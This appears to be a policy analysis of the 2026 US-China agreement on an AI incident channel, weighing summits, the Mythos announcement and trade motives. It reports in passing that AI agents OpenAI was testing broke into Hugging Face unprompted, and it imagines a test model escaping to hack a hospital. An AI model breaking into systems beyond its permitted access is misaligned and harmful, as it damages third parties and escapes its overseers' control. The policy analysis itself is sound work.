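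Ruhl wrote in 2024 that the world should not wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. How much harm a delay does depends on the measure. Warships serve for decades, so rules that arrived five years late still governed many of the same ships. The hotline has kept working since 1963 through several changes of equipment, and an AI channel could last similarly. But a shared test for dangerous abilities that took five years to negotiate would be designed for models that hardly anyone still used.

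## Why did the United States and China agree on an AI incident channel in 2026?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which they could have done in 2024. They were still rivals. The US government was about to tighten its chip controls again, the Chinese military had not become noticeably more open, and officials in the same US administration had dropped most talk of AI safety the year before.

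Both governments had also become worried about an American model that was very good at hacking. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and prominent people in the industry were saying publicly that development was going too fast. The two presidents had planned four meetings in one year, and a trade deal was still unfinished.

### From Mythos to the September summit

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April but did not offer it to the general public. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them, but attackers can also use it to break in.

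Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. It's a little unclear how firm this agreement was. China's foreign ministry confirmed it, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, but Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

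In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks for September. Preparations were at an early stage, and one Reuters source said that Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to the strongest Chinese models because of concern about what Mythos could do.

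Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue and might next meet in about two months. Lonergan quotes him as saying the reason was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

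Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published its list of results, which included the dialogue and the incident channel.

### The two texts compared

The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as Lonergan quotes it. The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

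| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

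The texts match so closely that officials almost certainly worked out the wording together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York meeting as the first.

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably matters little in practice, although many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and almost no incident today would meet that definition.

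A separate paragraph of the Chinese text covers the armed forces. It says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and it doesn't mention AI. Finance and economic officials prepared the AI channel, and neither text connects it to any military line. The officer near the disputed reef, with a false warning on the screen and a few minutes to decide, would therefore probably get more help from the memorandum than from the AI channel.

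Chinese officials described the purpose differently from Bessent. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and that they would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent spoke of making two competitors less opaque to each other. A channel could serve both purposes, but they require different messages. Stopping misuse by criminals would mostly involve exchanging warnings about other people, while reducing opacity would require each side to report its own failures.

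### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Elsewhere in the interview, as quoted by Lawder and Chiacu, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

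An uncrewed boat that fires on a patrol vessel without an order would violate the first version, but it may not violate the other two, because a single shot is hardly a major operation. None of the three defines "involved". A person who approves each target is involved, but arguably so is a person who switches the boat on in the morning. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons at least referred to human control.

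China's written account contains much less. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't say that he and Trump agreed on this, and his statement doesn't refer to military decisions. The account doesn't mention the incident channel either.

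Trump's account was also general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The specific claim about military decisions comes from Bessent's interview, not from the Chinese account.

The November understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation until Beijing confirms it. The White House had already announced one agreement, on the term "super intelligence", that China's own texts do not reflect. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, and leaders often agree on things that their staff write down later.

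### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun the dialogue, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports him as saying in the same speech that the two countries were still establishing it.

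There seems to be no public report of a separate session by early December. Either government could say that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen met the deadline, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But two presidents who also have to discuss tariffs, Taiwan and oil shipments can't do the detailed work of an expert meeting.

Bessent also said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Even if they shared only methods and no results, this would go beyond anything they had previously announced on evaluations.

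He described the channel as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". Each country would therefore use it to report its own accidents. This is the most useful kind of channel, but also the hardest to persuade countries to use.

Suppose a model being tested by a Chinese company gets onto the internet and breaks into the computers of an American hospital group. An engineer at the company notices at midnight. The company has to tell a Chinese government official, who has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report. The official then needs the name of an American who will answer, and the American has to know whom to warn and what to send back.

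The two governments have not published rules for any of these steps. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced a role for the companies, whose engineers would usually be the first to learn of an incident.

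The United States has not settled these matters at home. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, the standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still lists sharing incident information as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of companies that build models and those that use them.

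Officials may have settled more in private. Governments have good reasons not to publish a duty officer's telephone number. A secret list of reportable events could also work between two ministries, but it would work badly with companies, which can't promptly report an event they don't know is on the list.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used or tested the channel. This doesn't mean much yet, because even a good incident line may go unused for years. A test message would be better evidence of whether the channel works, since it can be sent without an incident.

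### Why did they agree to talk in May?

Alarm over Mythos is the most direct explanation for the May agreement. American officials gave this explanation to the Los Angeles Times, and the timing fits, since the summit came about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Such alarm is also consistent with Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and with China's interest in restricting foreign access to its own models even though Chinese companies would lose customers.

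The two governments feared slightly different things, and each was partly afraid of the other's models, so "shared fear" is a slightly misleading name for this. Bessent talked about models reaching criminals and other non-state groups. Beijing's reported priorities included Mythos itself and future American models, which suggests Chinese officials were worried about American power as well as crime. In November, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks.

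That did not have to prevent a deal. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only that both sides acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities". For example, banks in Shanghai and Chicago may run the same flawed software, regardless of who finds the flaw first.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Those partnerships cannot explain an agreement made in May. Such a fear could still have motivated Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's repeated statements that the United States was ahead, unless he did not believe them.

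Beijing also had motives that had little to do with AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi's emphasis on "strategic stability" in May appeared aimed at extending the trade war truce, gaining time, and heading off new tariffs and export controls. Talks on AI supported that effort and required little of Beijing. Washington had reasons to want calm too, but it kept competing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries around the time of the visit. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, prosecutors also unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

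### Did the summits do it?

Leaders want something to announce after a summit, and an incident channel suited both governments. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that after the May summit Washington promoted deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. The White House could list the channel among the summit's results, and China could present it as part of the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that Xi wanted.

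Even a modest agreement could stand out among the eight results China listed in September, which included two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo and a reminder that the countries were allies in the Second World War. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and extended the trade truce by only two months. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the new crisis-management mechanisms as an effort to make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized".

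But presidents had met before without creating a channel.

| Leaders' meeting | Before or after Mythos | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Before | Agreement to hold talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Before | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Gimhae Air Base, South Korea, 2025 | Before | None announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | After | Agreement to hold talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | After | Dialogue and incident channel |
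| Shenzhen, November 2026 | After | Understanding on military decisions, by the American account |

The 2025 meeting is the most useful comparison, because Trump was president and both governments wanted to calm their trade dispute, but they announced nothing on AI. By the next meeting Mythos existed, and they agreed to talk about AI. This is decent evidence that a summit and a wish for better trade relations were not enough by themselves to produce AI talks.

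The table also makes the May 2026 agreement look less impressive, because Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to roughly what Biden and Xi had agreed to at Woodside in 2023. The Woodside agreement led to the unproductive Geneva meeting, while the Beijing agreement led to a channel, so the alarm that brought the two governments back to talks can't fully explain the better result.

One difference was how soon the next summit would be. The Geneva delegations met six months after one summit and six months before the next, and the Americans arrived without particular deliverables in mind. Bessent and He met three days before Xi's visit began, and Bessent brought a specific, fairly small proposal. Refusing it would have meant one fewer item on the presidents' list of deliverables.

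The deadline may also help explain why the fear of a snub no longer mattered much. In the earlier hotline game, a government that feared embarrassment had to be fairly sure the other side would accept before it made an offer. Bessent told reporters about the proposal only after he had raised it with He in person, so he probably had a good idea of the answer by then. A refusal would also have been less embarrassing while the two presidents were praising each other in public.

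It also helped that the proposal was modest. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lim and Kok write that Beijing had objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Neither objection applied to a telephone line, which helps explain why the two governments chose this measure from the many on offer, though not when they chose it.

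### Did the July breach turn talks into a channel?

The Hugging Face breach might have changed what the talks were about, although it happened two months after the May agreement and so can't have caused it. In May, Bessent described the talks as a way of keeping dangerous models from non-state actors. Then, in the breach, a group of AI agents broke into the company without anyone ordering an attack. An incident channel is a sensible response to an accident of that kind, and by September the Americans were proposing that governments tell each other about incidents.

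This is the best version of the argument that a shock produced the channel, and it may be right, but the evidence for it is mostly the order of events. In the remarks reported by Lonergan and by Lim and Kok, Bessent cited transparency and national security and did not mention the breach. The idea of a channel was also at least two years old, and an official who already wanted a result for September could have taken it from any of several published proposals.

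Public alarm in September is a weaker explanation, because officials had been planning the talks since at least July. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that September. On 12 September, eight days before Bessent met He, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. But the essay also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger for the US and the world", so the alarm did not clearly favour cooperation with China. At most, the debate made it more useful for Trump to show progress on safety without slowing American companies.

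Alarm over Mythos therefore seems to have restarted the talks, and the September summit seems to have given officials a reason to reach an agreement. The truce in the trade war probably made both easier, because sanctions or new tariffs could have ended the meetings. We can only guess how much the breach contributed.

### Was any of this a crisis?

Governments had suffered from slow or missing messages during the Cuban missile crisis and after Chernobyl, but nobody has reported a similar problem between Washington and Beijing in 2026. The Mythos episode was a company's announcement about its own product. The Hugging Face breach was a real intrusion, but neither the attacker nor the target was Chinese, and nobody died.

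Both events could still count as focusing events under Birkland's definition, which includes the sudden discovery of possible harm. But if a worrying new model is enough to qualify, AI has had a crisis nearly every year, and the claim that governments were waiting for one explains very little. ChatGPT alarmed Chinese leaders in 2022, but the two governments did not create a channel then.

The speed of the agreement could support the crisis explanation. The governments announced the channel less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, about as quickly as the US–Soviet hotline and the nuclear accident convention followed their crises. But the United States and China agreed on much less. The nuclear convention specifies what kind of accident a state must report, and the hotline agreement provided for equipment and routes, while the AI agreement is one sentence in a list of summit results.

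The events of 2026 were probably more a warning than a crisis. Officials saw what a model could do to banks and hospitals before one did it on a large scale. That was enough to produce a small agreement between two governments that were already meeting, but Trump still did not welcome limits on AI, and the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### A real measure or a diluted one?

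The channel clearly passes two of the four tests for adoption, because states agreed to it and it connects rivals. No other AI measure with a procedure, even a promised one, passes both. The channel fails a third test because it has no record of use. It passes the fourth, having a procedure, only on a generous reading, because the two governments have agreed to create one but haven't disclosed what it is.

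For now the agreement is close to one of the forms of diluted adoption, a statement without a procedure for carrying it out. Unlike the 2024 nuclear statement, it leaves something to build. Sun described that work fairly in comments to Lim and Kok, listing designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents, and procedures for communicating in an emergency. A junior official in each capital could draft most of this in a few weeks if leaders wanted it.

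George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects it to take longer. He told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", whereas Sun thinks the mechanism does not need trust first. The Cold War cases mostly support Sun. American and Soviet naval officers wrote detailed rules for their ships while both navies were still planning to fight each other.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Lawder and Chiacu expect the meeting to deal with the tariff cuts and the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think that the unfinished tariff deal, new chip restrictions and changing politics in Washington could strain relations before the channel has had much time to develop.

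The hotline between Washington and Moscow began working ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. By 5 December 2026, ten weeks had passed since Xi's visit to Washington, and neither government had announced a test or a first message on the AI channel.
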